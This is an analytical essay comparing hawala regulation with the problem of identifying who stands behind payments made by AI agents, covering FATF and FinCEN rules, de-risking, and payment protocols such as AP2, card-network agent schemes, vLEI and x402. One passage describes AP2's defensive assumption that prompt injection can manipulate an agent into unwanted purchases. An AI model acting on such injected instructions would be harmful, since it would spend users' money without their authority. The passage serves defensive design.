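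The advisory seems to have changed what banks looked for. The share of reports concerning Latin America fell from 89% before it to 41% afterwards, and exchange houses in the Middle East became common in the reports. In New York, more than 90% of the reports about possible unregistered money businesses involved convenience or grocery stores and the Middle East. Hawaladars work from such shops, so the banks may have been finding them. The banks may also have been reporting whatever resembled the examples they had just read.

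FinCEN staff search these reports for words such as "unlicensed" and "unregistered", check whether the businesses involved are on the register, and contact those that aren't to find out whether they need to be. The register therefore helps even with brokers who never joined it, because officials can see that they are missing.

In an older American case, an unlicensed broker's bank account revealed more about who received the money than about who sent it. Between 1996 and 2003, about $22 million passed through the account of an ice cream shop in Brooklyn. The money came from 12 feeder accounts, including one in the name of a deli that had closed in 1998, which took in about $850,000 in 2001. It went to 25 other countries, and investigators identified one recipient in Yemen as a member of al-Qaeda. Customers had paid into the feeder accounts by cheque, wire transfer and cash, and cash deposits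 did not have to identify the person the money came from.

Police sometimes learn who sent the money only by arresting people. In 2011 Indian police caught two hawala operators and two people collecting money for a banned terrorist organisation, and recovered about $32,000. The four told police that the organisation's leaders had sent the money from abroad through a third country. The recipient could not have identified the broker who paid him, because the broker wore a scooter helmet when he delivered the cash.

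### The 2026 review

*Investigating Professional Money Laundering, Underground Banking, and the Use of HOSSPs* (FATF, 3 September 2026) draws on evidence from more than 50 jurisdictions. More than 80% of them named underground banking and hawala among the main channels or techniques used by professional money launderers, who clean other criminals' money for a fee. Nearly 90% said such systems existed on their territory, according to Moonstone's summary of the report, *Underground banking becomes 'money laundering as a service'*. One network processed about €500 million in eight months, mostly for drug traffickers.

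The 80% figure describes launderers, not hawala's customers as a whole. *The Hawala System*, a report by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), lists among its key findings that people use hawala overwhelmingly for legitimate purposes. Both claims can be true, because even if only one transfer in a hundred were criminal, hawala could still be a launderer's favourite channel. A supervisor would then have to pick that transfer out from 99 payments for rent and school fees.

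Reuters' *Misuse of informal money-transfer networks is growing worldwide, global watchdog says* (2026) reports FATF's announcement that criminal use of these networks has become a global problem and is growing. The evidence for growth is weaker than the headline suggests. According to Moonstone, FATF cautions that limits on detection make it impossible to measure robustly how common these activities are or to compare regions reliably. Better detection would also produce more cases, even if criminal use were not growing. The new percentages can't be compared with those from 2013, because FATF surveyed a different group of countries and asked different questions.

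Nukta's *FATF warns hawala and underground banking are fueling global money laundering* reports that criminal misuse is widespread whether or not a country legally recognises these systems. This suggests that legal status doesn't drive criminals out. It could still make a difference, because misuse could be widespread in both groups of countries but much heavier in one of them.

Nearly 70% of the respondents reported a shift to what FATF calls "digital hawala". In its simplest form, brokers coordinate over WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal and still hand out cash. In other cases, customers pay in by bank transfer or mobile wallet, and brokers settle with one another in stablecoins. Some authorities have found apps built specifically for hawala. Some jurisdictions also reported AI-based tools that route payments, manage accounts held in other people's names, or make transfers look ordinary.

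Paying in from a bank account records a customer's name, which paying in cash might not, but the name may be false. Crowdfund Insider's *Digital Hawala* describes an Indian gambling case in which some of the accounts that took deposits had been opened with stolen identities. Settlement in stablecoins may matter more in the long run. When the hawaladars in Dubai and Peshawar clear their last $200 through a bank, the bank at least has a record that the two do business together. If they clear it from one self-hosted wallet to another, no bank has a record of it, and the comparison that caught the Australian dealer can't be made.

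Authorities still find brokers by fairly old-fashioned means, such as tip-offs. Crowdfund Insider reports that a whistle-blower told Oman's central bank about people who were sending money to Pakistan without a licence. The bank's investigators got into a WhatsApp group offering cheap transfers, followed the payments, and identified six people linked to about $72,000 over a year. Polskie Radio's *Hawala, the world's underground bank* (2026) reports that journalists from the European Broadcasting Union's investigative network found 532 hawala brokers in a single WhatsApp group, "The traders of greater Europe".

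Britain requires hawala brokers to register as money service businesses. In February 2025 the National Crime Agency and tax officials still had to visit 44 hawala premises to warn brokers against working for people smugglers, The National (2025) reported. Such visits may deter brokers who would rather not know where the money comes from. UNODC's *We don't ask questions* takes its title from what a broker from Somalia told UN researchers about hawala. A rule that requires brokers to ask has to overcome that habit and the resistance of customers who like it.

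### The case against the rules

Some critics blame the rules rather than weak enforcement. Petterchak, in *In Defence of Hawala*, argues that American regulation is a poor fit for an informal, decentralised business, and that few brokers comply voluntarily as a result. He says hawaladars rarely charge more than 1% commission. Conventional firms charge several times as much, partly because they pay for premises, insurance, audits and compliance. A hawaladar who registers takes on some of these costs and has to compete with hawaladars who haven't registered.

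Petterchak estimates that about 83% of the industry is unregistered. That figure is at least a decade old, and it can't be as precise as it looks, because most countries in FATF's survey couldn't estimate how many unregulated brokers they had. He wants regulators to adapt the rules, not abolish them, so that brokers leave the underground economy.

Petterchak also has a lower opinion of hawala ledgers than FATF does. He writes that most unlicensed brokers keep them in a private shorthand that rarely identifies clients, and that some rely on memory. The two accounts are largely compatible, because a ledger can record every debt exactly and still be no use for finding a customer. According to Petterchak, licensed hawala firms in the Gulf and the United States follow standard accounting practices. This is some evidence that registration improves records, although brokers who already kept good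 books may also have been the most likely to register.

#### Closed accounts

The rules can lead banks to close the accounts of honest brokers. When banks drop a whole class of customers instead of judging each one, they call it de-risking. The direct evidence on hawaladars comes from Britain, where police and regulators taught banks and money transfer firms how criminals used hawala for about two years before FATF's 2013 report. Some of the banks closed high-risk accounts, and some institutions refused payments from third parties or insisted on independent audits. Suspicious activity reports increased in number and quality. FATF described all these changes, including the account closures, as an improved attitude to risk.

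That account doesn't say how many closures there were or separate the complicit brokers from the honest ones. An honest hawaladar needs a bank account to settle in a way that supervisors can follow, but he may lose it if he tells the bank what his business is, so he has a reason to call himself a travel agent, which may let him keep it. The UAE tries to avoid this by telling banks that they should accept registered providers.

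By 2026 FATF had accepted part of this criticism. In its new report, it warns that pressure to de-risk may push legitimate customers, and even some formal money transfer firms, into informal channels, according to Nukta. Participants at an October summit of the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, which brings together authorities, banks and civil society groups, found that uncertainty about the law also "breeds caution and de-risking", according to the coalition's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026).

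#### People with nowhere else to go

Stricter enforcement depends on customers having a regulated service to turn to, and many around Lake Chad have none. ENACT (2025), a study of informal money transfer in the region, found that people use informal brokers because there are few banks, the area is unsafe and official economic policies are strict. It also found that these brokers do no customer checks, and that Boko Haram pays smugglers through hawala. But closing the brokers down would hurt families who depend on remittances without giving them access to a bank.

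Where alternatives to hawala exist, they may be poor. Petterchak reports that Western Union charged about 7% to send money to Somalia and could deliver it to only one office, in the far north. A sender in Minneapolis with relatives in the south would have used a hawaladar whatever the law required.

FATF's answer is to combine targeted enforcement with measures that make formal services safe, affordable and efficient. According to Moonstone, FATF accepts that indiscriminate enforcement could deepen exclusion and make legitimate users' transfers harder to trace. This concedes most of what critics say about the effects. But FATF sets standards for governments, while banks decide whom to serve. Banks risk a fine for keeping a bad hawaladar and lose only a small account by dropping a good one, so general advice to be proportionate probably won't change their decisions.

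The benefits that would justify these costs are poorly measured. Firms spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year complying with rules against all kinds of financial crime, but recorded confiscations remain small and nobody measures how much crime the rules prevent, as GCFFC points out.

#### Better service instead of stricter checks

In April 2009 Pakistan's central bank and two ministries launched the Pakistan Remittance Initiative to compete with hawala. FATF described it as a possible model. Banks made around 400 new arrangements with partners abroad. A new payment system let banks credit money to an account at another bank the same day, and a bank that was late owed the customer compensation. Migrants could complain to a 24-hour call centre.

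Remittances through official channels grew from $7.8 billion in the financial year 2009 to $13.9 billion in 2013. It is unclear how much of the increase came from hawala, because official remittances had been rising for years before the initiative and migrants may also have been earning more. But a sender who switches from hawala to a bank becomes identifiable even if no hawaladar registers, because banks already check their customers.

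The Dutch central bank surveyed 1,680 migrants in the Netherlands in a study that FATF summarised. Those who regularly used internet banking for other things were more likely to send money home through a bank. Cost, ease of use and the services available in the destination country also affected how migrants sent money. The study concluded that lower prices, financial education and mobile services could bring more people into regulated channels.

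A regime for AI agents would face the same low uptake, or perhaps worse, because an operator with a laptop has no shop that an inspector could visit or a neighbour could report. Checks that cost more than a typical small payment would drive out honest users first. Supervisors would also need a second source to compare with what operators declared about themselves, as AUSTRAC had in the dealer's banks. Card payments already provide such a source, but a self-hosted wallet may not. When GCFFC's participants discussed problems that no institution is responsible for, they singled out identifying who controls a crypto wallet.

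## In an AI agent's payment, who corresponds to the hawala operator?

The hawaladar in Dubai deals with the customer, takes the cash, sends the instruction to Peshawar and records the transfer. FATF could put every duty on him because he did all four jobs. When an AI agent pays, different parties may do these jobs. Often the agent only sends the instruction, on the payer's behalf. A hawaladar is an intermediary with his own customers, whereas an AI agent that buys headphones is more like a nephew whom the worker sends to the shop with the money.

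In other arrangements, a platform or the AI agent itself acts more like a hawala operator. A platform may collect money from many customers and let AI agents spend it, or an AI agent may hold the key to a crypto wallet and forward money for strangers. Legal tests for who is transmitting money determine whether anyone has to check those customers, and these tests predate AI agents.

### Who counts as transmitting money?

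A money or value transfer service has to take in value and pay it out, and FATF excludes firms that only supply financial institutions with messaging or other support systems. A company that never receives the money, and whose software only sends payment instructions to a bank, therefore doesn't fit the definition easily.

For crypto, FATF added the virtual asset service provider (VASP) to its standards in October 2018. A VASP is a natural or legal person that, as a business, exchanges, transfers or safeguards virtual assets for someone else. A developer who lets an AI agent spend $20 of his own USDC on shipping data is not a VASP, because he has no customers. He would be one if he charged other people to send their money through the same software and wallet.

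The American test depends on who controls the value. FinCEN's May 2019 guidance on crypto businesses sets out four questions about wallets: who owns the value, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, and whether the intermediary has total independent control over the value. A company that holds its customers' wallets for them is a money transmitter. The term doesn't cover someone who pays for goods from his own self-hosted wallet, or a provider that holds only a second key and can't move money without the customer's key.

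American policy has shifted since then, though control still matters most. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder of the crypto mixing service Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. He had argued that users always controlled their own money. Later that month a Justice Department official said the department would not bring certain new charges over truly decentralised software if the accused had no custody of users' assets. His statement concerned prosecutions and didn't change who has to register.

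Britain and the EU also regulate firms that only send the instruction. A payment initiation service provider starts a payment from a customer's account with another provider, at the customer's request, as the consultancy Buckingham Capital Consulting explains. It does not have to hold the money, but British law still requires it to carry out customer checks. The EU is replacing the directive that defines this category with a new regulation, which negotiators provisionally agreed on in November 2025.

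Participants at the June roundtable applied this category to AI agents. According to Clifford Chance's notes, choosing the best product isn't regulated (unless the product is itself a regulated investment), but initiating the payment is. The AI agent's operator would therefore have to be regulated or work through a regulated firm. That requirement makes sense for a company that offers an AI agent to the public, but it is hard to see how it could apply to someone who runs an AI agent on a laptop to pay from his own account, since he isn't providing a service to anyone.

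The tests give different answers in three common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Customer | Who transmits the money | Who must check the customer | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawala | The worker | The hawaladar | The hawaladar | Whose money the worker is carrying |
| A shopper's AI agent pays by card | The shopper | The bank, through the card network | The bank that issued the card | Who gave the instruction |
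| A platform's AI agents spend pooled money | Each depositor | The platform | The platform | Who the depositors are, to everyone but the platform |
| An AI agent forwards strangers' money | Each stranger | The operator, through the AI agent | The operator | The senders, the recipients and the operator |

### A shopper's AI agent with a bank card

When ChatGPT buys headphones with a shopper's card, the hawaladar's closest counterpart is the bank that issued the card. The shopper is the bank's customer, and the bank pays out the money and checked his identity when he applied for the card. OpenAI passes on an instruction and a token. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks that systems that only store card details or pass them to merchants may need no authorisation in Britain. The headphone shop isn't a financial institution and doesn't have to check anyone's identity.

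If the AI agent instead initiated a bank transfer from the shopper's account to make the same purchase, its operator might need authorisation as a payment initiation provider. An investigator would gain little from this, because the bank already knows whose account it is. But both the bank and the operator, which received the shopper's original request, would then have duties.

The bank knows its customer but can't be sure who gave the instruction. British and EU rules reduce this uncertainty through strong customer authentication, which requires two independent proofs from three categories: something the customer knows, something they have, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) points out that these checks assume a human who types a PIN or answers a notification. One workaround is to give the AI agent a token, limited in time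 and scope, showing that the customer has already passed the checks.

Such a token proves less the longer it lasts. In ChatGPT Wallet, the user approves each purchase, so the bank gets new evidence every time. Suppose instead that a shopper authenticates once and lets an AI agent spend up to $300 over a month. In the third week, his son opens the app and asks for a video game. The bank has evidence that the shopper approved the arrangement, but not that he asked for the game. Children borrowed bank cards before AI agents existed, but the agent removes a step at which someone might have noticed.

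### Can software be a person acting for the customer?

FATF requires financial institutions to verify that anyone who claims to act for a customer is authorised to do so, and to identify that person and verify their identity. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, a page from FATF's Caribbean partner, reproduces the rule. Because of this rule, a clerk in Dubai who brings a building firm's money must show his own papers as well as proof that he may act for the firm.

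This is probably the existing rule that best fits a shopper's AI agent, but it gets little attention. *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, a December 2025 opinion piece by Gorelov, calls for a new framework without mentioning this rule. Gorelov argues that American anti-money-laundering law might require banks to link every AI agent to a verified customer. FATF asks more of banks when a customer's representative is human, because they must also identify the representative.

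Examples of people who act for a customer, published by New Zealand's financial markets regulator, the FMA, include a second cardholder on a spouse's account, someone with a power of attorney, and a person the customer has authorised to log in to the account with a password. An AI agent with the customer's banking login does much the same thing as the person with the password.

On an ordinary reading, though, software can't be such a person. FATF's standards distinguish natural persons from legal persons, such as companies, and an AI agent is neither. It has no passport or company registration that a bank could verify. It also can't be the beneficial owner, who is always a natural person. The bank is supposed to look for a human at the end of the chain, however many AI agents pass on the instruction.

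The rule could still apply to AI agents in several ways, the simplest of which is to treat the agent as a tool, like a web browser. The shopper is then acting for himself, and there is no representative to identify. Several participants at the June roundtable took a similar view. Some objected to personifying AI and called its identity a red herring, and one expected the matter to come down to who owns the hardware. Treating the agent as a tool fits better when the user approves every purchase than when the agent decides on its own that a price has fallen far enough to buy.

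A bank could instead treat the company that runs the AI agent as the representative. If the company holds the login and its software decides when to pay, it closely resembles the FMA's person with a password. A large platform would be easy to identify, and the bank would have to do it only once, but identifying thousands of small operators would be much more work. If the shopper runs the AI agent himself, the operator and the customer are the same person, so the bank would learn nothing new.

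The bank could also apply only the part of the rule that concerns authority. A program has no date of birth to verify, but the bank can find out what the customer has allowed it to do. A consultation draft from AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, would suit this approach. *Article 16 Identification and verification of the person purporting to act* (2026) would make firms verify the "existence and extent" of a representative's power. For an AI agent, the extent could be a cap of $150, a list of permitted shops and an expiry date. AMLA wrote the draft with human representatives in mind and may still change it, but checking the extent of a power seems more useful for software than for a person, since the bank could enforce the limits automatically.

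This approach seems the most practical, because it works whether the AI agent is a tool or the company behind it is a representative. But the rule only covers those who claim to act for someone else. An AI agent that logs in with the shopper's password looks to the bank like the shopper, so the bank has no representative to ask about. Countries also apply the rule unevenly. When the United States wrote its customer identification rule for banks in 2003, it excluded people who only have signing authority over an account from the definition of a customer. American banks would have little reason to be stricter about software than about a human signatory.

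### A platform that holds its customers' money

Suppose a company takes $500 from each of 1,000 small businesses, holds the $500,000 in one bank account, and lets AI agents buy the businesses' supplies. When an AI agent pays a printer $40 on behalf of one customer, the company has accepted money from one party and paid it to another. It therefore does all the hawaladar's jobs and looks like a money transfer service under FATF's definition. If it held stablecoins instead, it would look like a VASP. The AI agent is like a clerk at the company. Because it isn't a separate business, the rule that a provider must keep a list of its payout agents wouldn't obviously cover it.

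The platform's bank has checked the platform and its owners, but it sees only $40 leaving a company account, and the printer sees only a payment from the platform. Neither can identify customer 612, just as the hawaladars' bank couldn't identify the worker. Only the platform's ledger connects the payment to the customer. The name in that ledger may be false unless the platform verified it, and a platform that doesn't think of itself as a financial business may never have tried to.

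Many platforms will be harder to classify than this one. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, describes a range of American cases. At one end, regulators are likely to treat a tool as mere technology if it carries out payments its user has already authorised and can't redirect, withhold or delay them. At the other end, a platform may need licences if it pools users' money, holds or shares their wallet keys, or can override, pause or redirect payments, even if it markets itself as a shopping assistant.

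A careful company would want to be able to stop an AI agent that starts sending money to a fraudster, but the power to stop payments is part of what may make the company a money transmitter. Klungness and colleagues note that the standard could apply to platforms whose controls exist to prevent fraud. A company that wants to avoid licences in every state therefore has some reason to leave those controls out. FinCEN's treatment of second keys offers one way around this, because a provider can refuse to sign a suspicious payment without being able to make one. But FinCEN doesn't issue the state licences, and Klungness and colleagues say it is unclear how federal or state authorities will resolve these questions.

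A platform might also avoid the question by changing how it bills. Suppose it buys the printing with its own money and invoices customer 612 at the end of the month. It is then reselling supplies, and American rules exempt businesses that move money only as an integral part of selling something else. The platform may no longer have to verify its customers, even though the AI agents and the purchases are the same as before. Customer 612 will probably still pay the invoice from an account at a bank that has verified the customer's identity.

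A licensed platform that checks every customer may still miss the people behind them, because a customer may be collecting money from others. Crypto firms already have this problem. FATF's *Virtual Assets* (2026) reports that some offshore virtual asset service providers have opened accounts at licensed firms by posing as ordinary retail users, then processed illicit transactions far above normal retail volumes. Such volumes are a useful clue when customers are human but a weaker one for AI agents, which, as Freshfields notes, can legitimately make many payment requests within seconds.

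### An AI agent that forwards strangers' money

Suppose that someone gives an AI agent the key to a self-hosted wallet and advertises a transfer service. A stranger sends it $100 in USDC and a recipient's address, and the agent forwards $99 and keeps $1 for its operator. Developers can already give an AI agent this kind of control. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues) describes OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which a language model can hold a wallet's private key or have delegated power to sign.

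In practice, this AI agent is closer to a hawaladar than any other. It deals with the customers, takes their money and pays it out, while the blockchain keeps the record. But it can't register, because a VASP has to be a natural or legal person, so the duties fall on whoever runs the AI agent as a business. FinCEN's 2019 guidance reached a similar result for simpler machines. It treats the owner-operator of a kiosk that swaps cash for crypto as a money transmitter, and applies the same reasoning to decentralised applications that accept and transmit value, even if they don't operate for profit.

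The operator should therefore register, and should identify the stranger who sent the $100. If he doesn't, and nobody knows who he is, no one else is obliged to identify the sender. FATF says that direct transfers between self-hosted wallets fall outside the anti-money-laundering duties it sets, and calls the lack of anyone obliged to report suspicions a "structural gap". Of the 66 countries that rated the risk of such transfers, 58 called it high. Only 31 of 133 countries said they collected and assessed figures on these transfers.

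An AI agent that forwards money for strangers is part of a business that has a duty to check its customers, while a person who pays his own bill from his own wallet has no duty to check anyone. Both payments may appear on the blockchain as a transfer from one address to another, so an authority can't tell from a single payment whether someone has broken the law. With a shop that pays out money for dozens of unrelated people, an authority can at least see the premises and the customers waiting there.

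A stablecoin's issuer may be able to help. Some issuers can freeze tokens when the police ask, and FATF suggests that they could also report suspicions. A July 2025 law gives American issuers of payment stablecoins the anti-money-laundering duties of financial institutions. An issuer knows the customers who buy tokens directly from it, but the tokens may have changed hands many times before the stranger sends his $100.

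FATF has already faced a similar problem in decentralised finance (DeFi), where programs on a blockchain provide services such as exchange or lending. A DeFi arrangement falls under FATF's standards if a natural or legal person has control or sufficient influence over it, according to A&O Shearman's *FATF report on regulatory challenges from decentralised finance* (2026). FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance* (2026) updates its 2021 guidance, which told authorities to consider who profits from a service and who can change its settings. According to the trade site Unlock Blockchain, regulators should look past a project's own claim to be decentralised, although arrangements that are truly decentralised remain outside the standards.

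The same test would probably cover most AI agents that forward money. Someone wrote the instructions and can change them, someone pays for the computer, and someone collects the $1 fees. An operator who claimed that nobody controlled the AI agent would have to explain why none of these people did. An AI agent that paid for its own computing and whose instructions nobody could change might fall outside the standards, but that would be unusual.

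Experience with DeFi suggests that a sound test may achieve very little. In FATF's 2026 survey, 132 of 142 countries had not identified any DeFi arrangement on their territory that qualified as a VASP. Some may have had none, but only four countries had imposed licensing or registration requirements, only two had licensed or registered an arrangement, and one reported taking enforcement action. FATF attributes these low numbers to the difficulty of working out who is in control, to arrangements that cross borders and often have no formal legal structure, and to supervisors who lack resources and expertise. Hawala supervisors in 2013 had some of the same problems, but they were looking for shops, which are easier to find.

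### Does a regulated firm always stand behind the payment?

People who work on AI payments disagree about whether the technology poses new problems. At the June roundtable, several participants leaned towards calling it evolutionary. They argued that courts and regulators had already dealt with automated trading and AI-signed documents, and that the legal problem of people acting through agents is older than computers. UK Finance's *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), a submission from a trade body for 300 financial firms, also favours applying existing technology-neutral rules over writing new ones. On this view, a bank or payment firm has already checked the customer, and there is no new hawaladar to register.

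The opening presentation at the same roundtable, by contrast, warned that developers were building the infrastructure for machine payments largely outside the reach of payments regulation. Participants also worried that regulators who could reach only financial firms would put the whole burden on them and leave technology companies and payment protocols unregulated. They noted that banks can already end up paying for crypto fraud.

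The relay services in x402, called facilitators, are hard to classify. A facilitator submits a payment to the blockchain, but the payer's signature has already fixed the amount and the recipient. Since the facilitator never has independent control over the money, it probably isn't a money transmitter under the 2019 guidance. But FATF defines a transfer as conducting a transaction for someone else that moves a virtual asset from one address to another, which could describe a facilitator quite well. A facilitator that handles thousands of payments a day may therefore have to check its customers in one country but not in another.

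The two camps are partly talking about different payments. The first camp is right about cards and bank accounts, because a bank has checked the account holder. The second is right about self-hosted wallets, although Hodge's estimates suggest that little money is involved so far. If that changes, identifying who is behind these payments will depend heavily on how often people convert stablecoins back into ordinary money. Regulated exchanges may check the person who buys the first tokens and the person who cashes them in. But if AI agents earn and spend the same tokens for months in between, those two people may have nothing to do with most of the payments.

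Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has gradually moved away from the view that existing rules are enough. In March 2026 it said it would consider whether payments by AI agents needed new or different regulation, which Payment Expert (2026) called a notable step for a regulator that usually applies existing frameworks to new technology. By October it was planning a framework for AI agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons thinks a new regulated category could emerge for payment initiation by AI agents.

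In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out what the regulator expects in the meantime from financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some products may need authorisation at launch, and others may come to need it as they change. A company can't escape the rules by calling itself a technology provider. But the FCA noted that Parliament sets the boundary of regulation, so the regulator can't extend its reach on its own to every company that builds payment software.

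A regulator can put pressure on the firms it already regulates. The FCA told its firms to work out how they would know that they were dealing with an AI agent and what the customer had allowed it to do. It also asked them to consider whether to accept payments that an AI agent instructs or that come from a wallet the agent controls. The UAE uses its banks against unregistered hawaladars in a similar way, which works because a hawaladar usually needs a bank account eventually. But an AI agent that buys shipping data with USDC may deal only with a data seller, which isn't a financial firm and has no such duty.

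## How can a payment be tied to the person behind the AI agent?

A hawaladar ties a transfer to a person by checking an identity card and writing down the number. An AI agent has no card, but it can carry a signed file that shows who authorized it to pay. Technology companies, card networks and standards bodies are designing such files, mainly to settle disputes over unwanted purchases and prevent fraud, but the files could also help investigators.

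All the designs rely on digital signatures. A signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. Only the private key can produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check it and can tell whether someone has altered the file since. In a complete system, a payment would go through these steps:

1. A bank or another trusted firm verifies a person or company and issues a credential that contains their public key.
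2. That person or company, the principal, signs a credential for the AI agent, which contains the AI agent's own public key.
3. The principal also signs a mandate, which sets the purpose of the payments, a limit and an expiry date. Some designs put the mandate and the credential in one file.
4. When the AI agent pays, it presents these files and signs the payment with its own key.
5. The recipient or the bank checks each signature and compares the payment with the mandate.
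6. The parties keep the signed files as a record.
7. If the principal revokes the authority, the next check should fail.

People who propose "Know Your Agent" (KYA) checks for AI agents usually mean some version of these steps. No current design covers every step, and most leave the identity check to somebody else.

### Credentials that a stranger can check

Such files are usually *verifiable credentials*. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the best-known standard for them. An issuer signs a set of statements about a holder, who can then show them to a verifier. For example, a bank might issue a credential to a customer's phone, and a shop could check the bank's signature without contacting the bank.

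The holder can often reveal some statements and hide others. For example, she can prove that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth. This protects privacy, but a shop's records may then not contain the customer's name. The signature proves only that the issuer made the statement. If a bank accepted a forged passport, it will have issued an authentic credential with a false name.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

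Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, argues that existing payment systems offer limited support for delegating authority to software and for proving what the user intended. AP2 addresses both problems with mandates. According to PayPal, these were all W3C verifiable credentials in the early version. The current version uses a related format that makes it easy to hide individual fields.

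AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the AI agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what the agent may spend. Either kind can be open, meaning it sets conditions, or closed, meaning it authorises a single purchase.

Suppose a user wants an AI agent to buy a pair of sneakers as soon as the price drops below $200, even if the user is asleep. The AI agent drafts open mandates that state this condition. The user reads them on a screen that no language model controls and approves them with a fingerprint, which triggers the signature. The mandates contain the AI agent's public key, so a program that copies them can't use them without the matching private key.

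During the night, the price falls to $199. The shop signs the details of the basket, and the AI agent signs closed mandates for exactly that basket. The agent sends the payment mandates to a "credential provider", such as the user's digital wallet, which compares them with the user's conditions and releases a payment token. The shop checks the checkout mandates in the same way. Both closed mandates contain a code computed from the basket, so the code no longer matches if anyone changes the shoes or the price. The shop and its payment processor then sign receipts.

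AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI agent reads. AP2 therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker and requires ordinary, predictable code to do the checking. A manipulated AI agent might still buy poor sneakers, but these checks should prevent it from spending $2,000 on them.

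AP2 reveals much less about the user. A closed payment mandate must include the shop's name, the amount and the payment instrument, but it has no field for the payer's name. The user's identity depends on who signed the open mandate, and AP2 allows two arrangements:

- An outside issuer, such as a bank, may have given the user a credential to sign with. AP2 doesn't specify how the issuer should check the user. In its worked example, the user reveals the last four digits of a card, the card network and a credential number, but no name.
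- The company that provides the AI agent may sign on the user's behalf. The shop then has to trust that company. If it lets people sign up with only an email address, it can produce flawless mandates for users it couldn't name.

AP2 also lets one company take on several or all of the roles. The company that runs the AI agent could then obtain the user's consent, supply the payment token and verify the mandates. AUSTRAC was able to expose the Australian money dealer because his banks kept separate figures. If one company writes and checks every file, a regulator may have no independent record to compare.

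AP2 also specifies little about what happens after the payment. It leaves record retention to others and sets no minimum period like FATF's five years. It has no revocation procedure of its own and relies mainly on mandates expiring quickly, after an hour in its examples.

### What the card networks check

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay help shops tell approved AI agents from other automated visitors. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the AI agent signs its request to the shop, and the shop verifies the signature with the AI agent's public key. The shop or its infrastructure provider also checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved AI agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The request shows whether the AI agent is there to browse or buy and whether the consumer already has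 an account with the shop, and it may include payment details.

*Securing agentic commerce*, by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that worked with both networks, adds that each request is valid only briefly and cannot be reused. It also claims that merchants can link an AI agent to a consumer's identity. Judging by VentureBeat's account of Visa's data, this "identity" is little more than a customer account at the shop, which might contain a nickname and a delivery address. The registry covers software and not its users, much as a remittance provider's list of payout agents shows which grocery took the cash but not who brought it in.

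The bank that issued the card has already identified the cardholder, but it has had no standard way to see what the cardholder told the AI agent to do. EMVCo, which manages the specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by AI agents and asked for comments. The framework would give the parties to a card payment access to what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). This information could be hard to use if it comes in several competing formats. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make their protocols work together, according to McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026).

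### A mandate from a company officer

When a company pays through an AI agent, a bank needs to know whether the agent acts for the company and whether the person who authorised it had the power to do so. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is an international code that identifies a company or other organisation. The verifiable LEI (vLEI), a digital credential built on that code, lets a company prove who it is and which officers may act for it. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees both.

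GLEIF's working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (September 2026) proposes extending this chain to software with an Agent Mandate Credential. The company has a vLEI, its chief financial officer has a credential for her role, and she issues the new credential to an AI agent. It would set out what kinds of payment the agent may make, to whom, up to what amount and for how long. The agent can then order a payment without the company's banking password. The payment provider follows the signatures from the agent to the officer and from the officer to the company, and checks that nobody has revoked the authority.

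Experts disagree about whether the AI agent needs an identity of its own. GLEIF cites a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that would give AI agents identities and credentials separate from their users'. GLEIF itself thinks verifying an AI agent's authority may be enough. Developers constantly change an AI agent's parts, which include models, tools and sometimes other AI agents, so it is hard to define what a permanent identity would identify. GLEIF's approach seems sufficient for tracing a payment to a person, since an investigator mainly needs to know who authorised the AI agent.

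GLEIF has an interest in wider use of its identifiers, but the paper acknowledges gaps. Nobody has settled the credential's exact fields or built a standard interface for payment providers to check it. It is also unclear whether an AI agent should be able to pass its authority to another AI agent. AP2's specification doesn't cover that question either.

### What x402 carries

x402 does much less. For a basic payment in USDC, the AI agent signs an authorisation that contains the payer's and the recipient's wallet addresses, the amount, a time window and a number that prevents reuse. It doesn't include the payer's name, a company or a mandate.

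This makes x402 easy to use, because an operator can start without opening an account for the AI agent. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects decentralised finance to be the first testing ground for AI agents that deal with one another, for much the same reason. Software can transact from a blockchain address without the account opening and customer checks that conventional finance requires.

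Developers can add identity checks to x402. AP2's sample code includes a purchase in which the AI agent presents mandates and then pays through x402. GLEIF suggests that a data seller could serve only buyers who present a vLEI credential. Visa is working with Coinbase to make its Trusted Agent Protocol compatible with x402, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*. But a seller who doesn't ask for credentials will still receive only a payment and an address.

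Cost may discourage sellers from asking for credentials. GLEIF cites figures from Base that put the average x402 payment on Base at about 39 cents in May 2026. It warns that if millions of AI agents make thousands of tiny payments a day, checking a chain of four credentials could cost as much as the payment. Sellers could reduce the cost by checking a regular buyer once a day instead of at every purchase, but they might then miss a credential revoked between checks.

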